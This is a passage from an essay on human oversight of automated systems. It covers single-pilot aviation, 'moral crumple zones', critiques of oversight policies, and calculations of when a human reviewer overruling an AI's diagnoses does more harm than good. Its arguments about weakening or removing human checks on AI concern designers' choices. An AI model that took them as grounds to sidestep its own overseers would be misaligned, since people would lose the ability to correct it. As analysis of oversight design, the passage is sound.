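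One reason was that a lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as another pilot. A colleague can notice odd inputs, closing eyes, sweating or a change in skin colour and then ask a question, whereas a monitoring device checks only for the signs its designers chose.

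Another reason was the loss of cross-checking. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back to the cockpit.

The second pilot may also be slow to help after waking. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, and until it passes, a pilot who was sleeping a few metres away may be little more help than an engineer on a bad phone line. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have only 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer think clearly enough to put on an oxygen mask.

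The study doesn't establish that flying this way would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of their new systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well these would work. In one simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the regulator has paused work on new rules until cockpits can match the safety of having two pilots.

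Two pilots can also make the same mistake, as the copilots of Air France 447 did when neither recognised the stall. An aircraft maker could reasonably argue that a good automatic stall display would have helped more than the second copilot, although such a display wouldn't help if a crew had chosen the wrong airport.

### Someone to blame

A company might also keep a person on duty who can't really check anything. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that such people can end up taking the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

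*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. AI agents may make this worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

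This criticism clearly applies to an operator who confirms the assistant program's advice using the same screen as the program. But it's a criticism of pretending that someone can diagnose a fault, so a company could answer it by giving the operator independent evidence, training, time and authority, and testing whether these are enough. Alternatively, it could remove the role and take responsibility for showing that the machine is safe without it.

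Removing the human check would sometimes lead to better machines. If Boeing had not counted on pilots to correct MCAS, it would have found it much harder to justify software that relied on a single sensor. But removing the pilots' cutoff switches without improving the software would have doomed the first Lion Air crew as well.

A company can also give people a smaller job that they can do. The tank's operator could have the authority to close the valve, just as a junior sailor can halt flight operations on an aircraft carrier. The operator would have to call an engineer but would not have to diagnose the float. It would then be harder to blame the operator for missing a fault that nobody had trained them to recognise.

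### When the machine is the better diagnostician

Machines now do some difficult work better than people with years of training. In the missile-interceptor experiments, 56 per cent of the agents' accepted programs passed all million tests, compared with 22 per cent of the students' programs in 1986. The comparison is rough, because students aren't experts and the AI models' training data may have included the well-known specification. But even GPT-4 outscored physicians in the 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, and today's models are far stronger.

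If the machine is usually right, a person who can overrule it may do more harm than good. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 faults and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of these errors but also overrules 2 per cent of the right answers. The reviewer has fixed 5 diagnoses and spoiled about 20. The limit on wrongful overruling gets stricter as the AI improves:

| AI's errors in 1,000 diagnoses | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right answers the reviewer can overrule before doing net harm |
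|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 198 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,998 |

Few people could be that restrained and still catch half the errors if they had only the AI's own information. But if the AI has no reading from the sight glass, an operator who looks at it has information the AI lacks, even without being the better diagnostician. A camera pointed at the glass could remove that advantage, but only where somebody had thought to install one.

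People may also make different mistakes from machines. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This suggests that a person may add more to a group of models than another model would, but the figures compare models with models and people with people, so they don't measure how far a person's errors differ from a model's. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old now. And people who read a model's answer first may make mistakes more like the model's, which would make them less useful as a check.

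The harm from wrongly overruling the AI depends on what the person is allowed to do. Suppose the reviewer can't replace the AI's diagnosis but can stop the process while an engineer investigates. If an unnecessary stop costs $10,000 and an uncorrected error costs $1 million, the 20 needless stops cost about $200,000 and catching the 5 errors saves $5 million. Even a reviewer much worse than the AI at diagnosis would be well worth employing. A pilot over the Atlantic can't stop the flight while someone investigates, and overruling a system that is working correctly could cause an accident.
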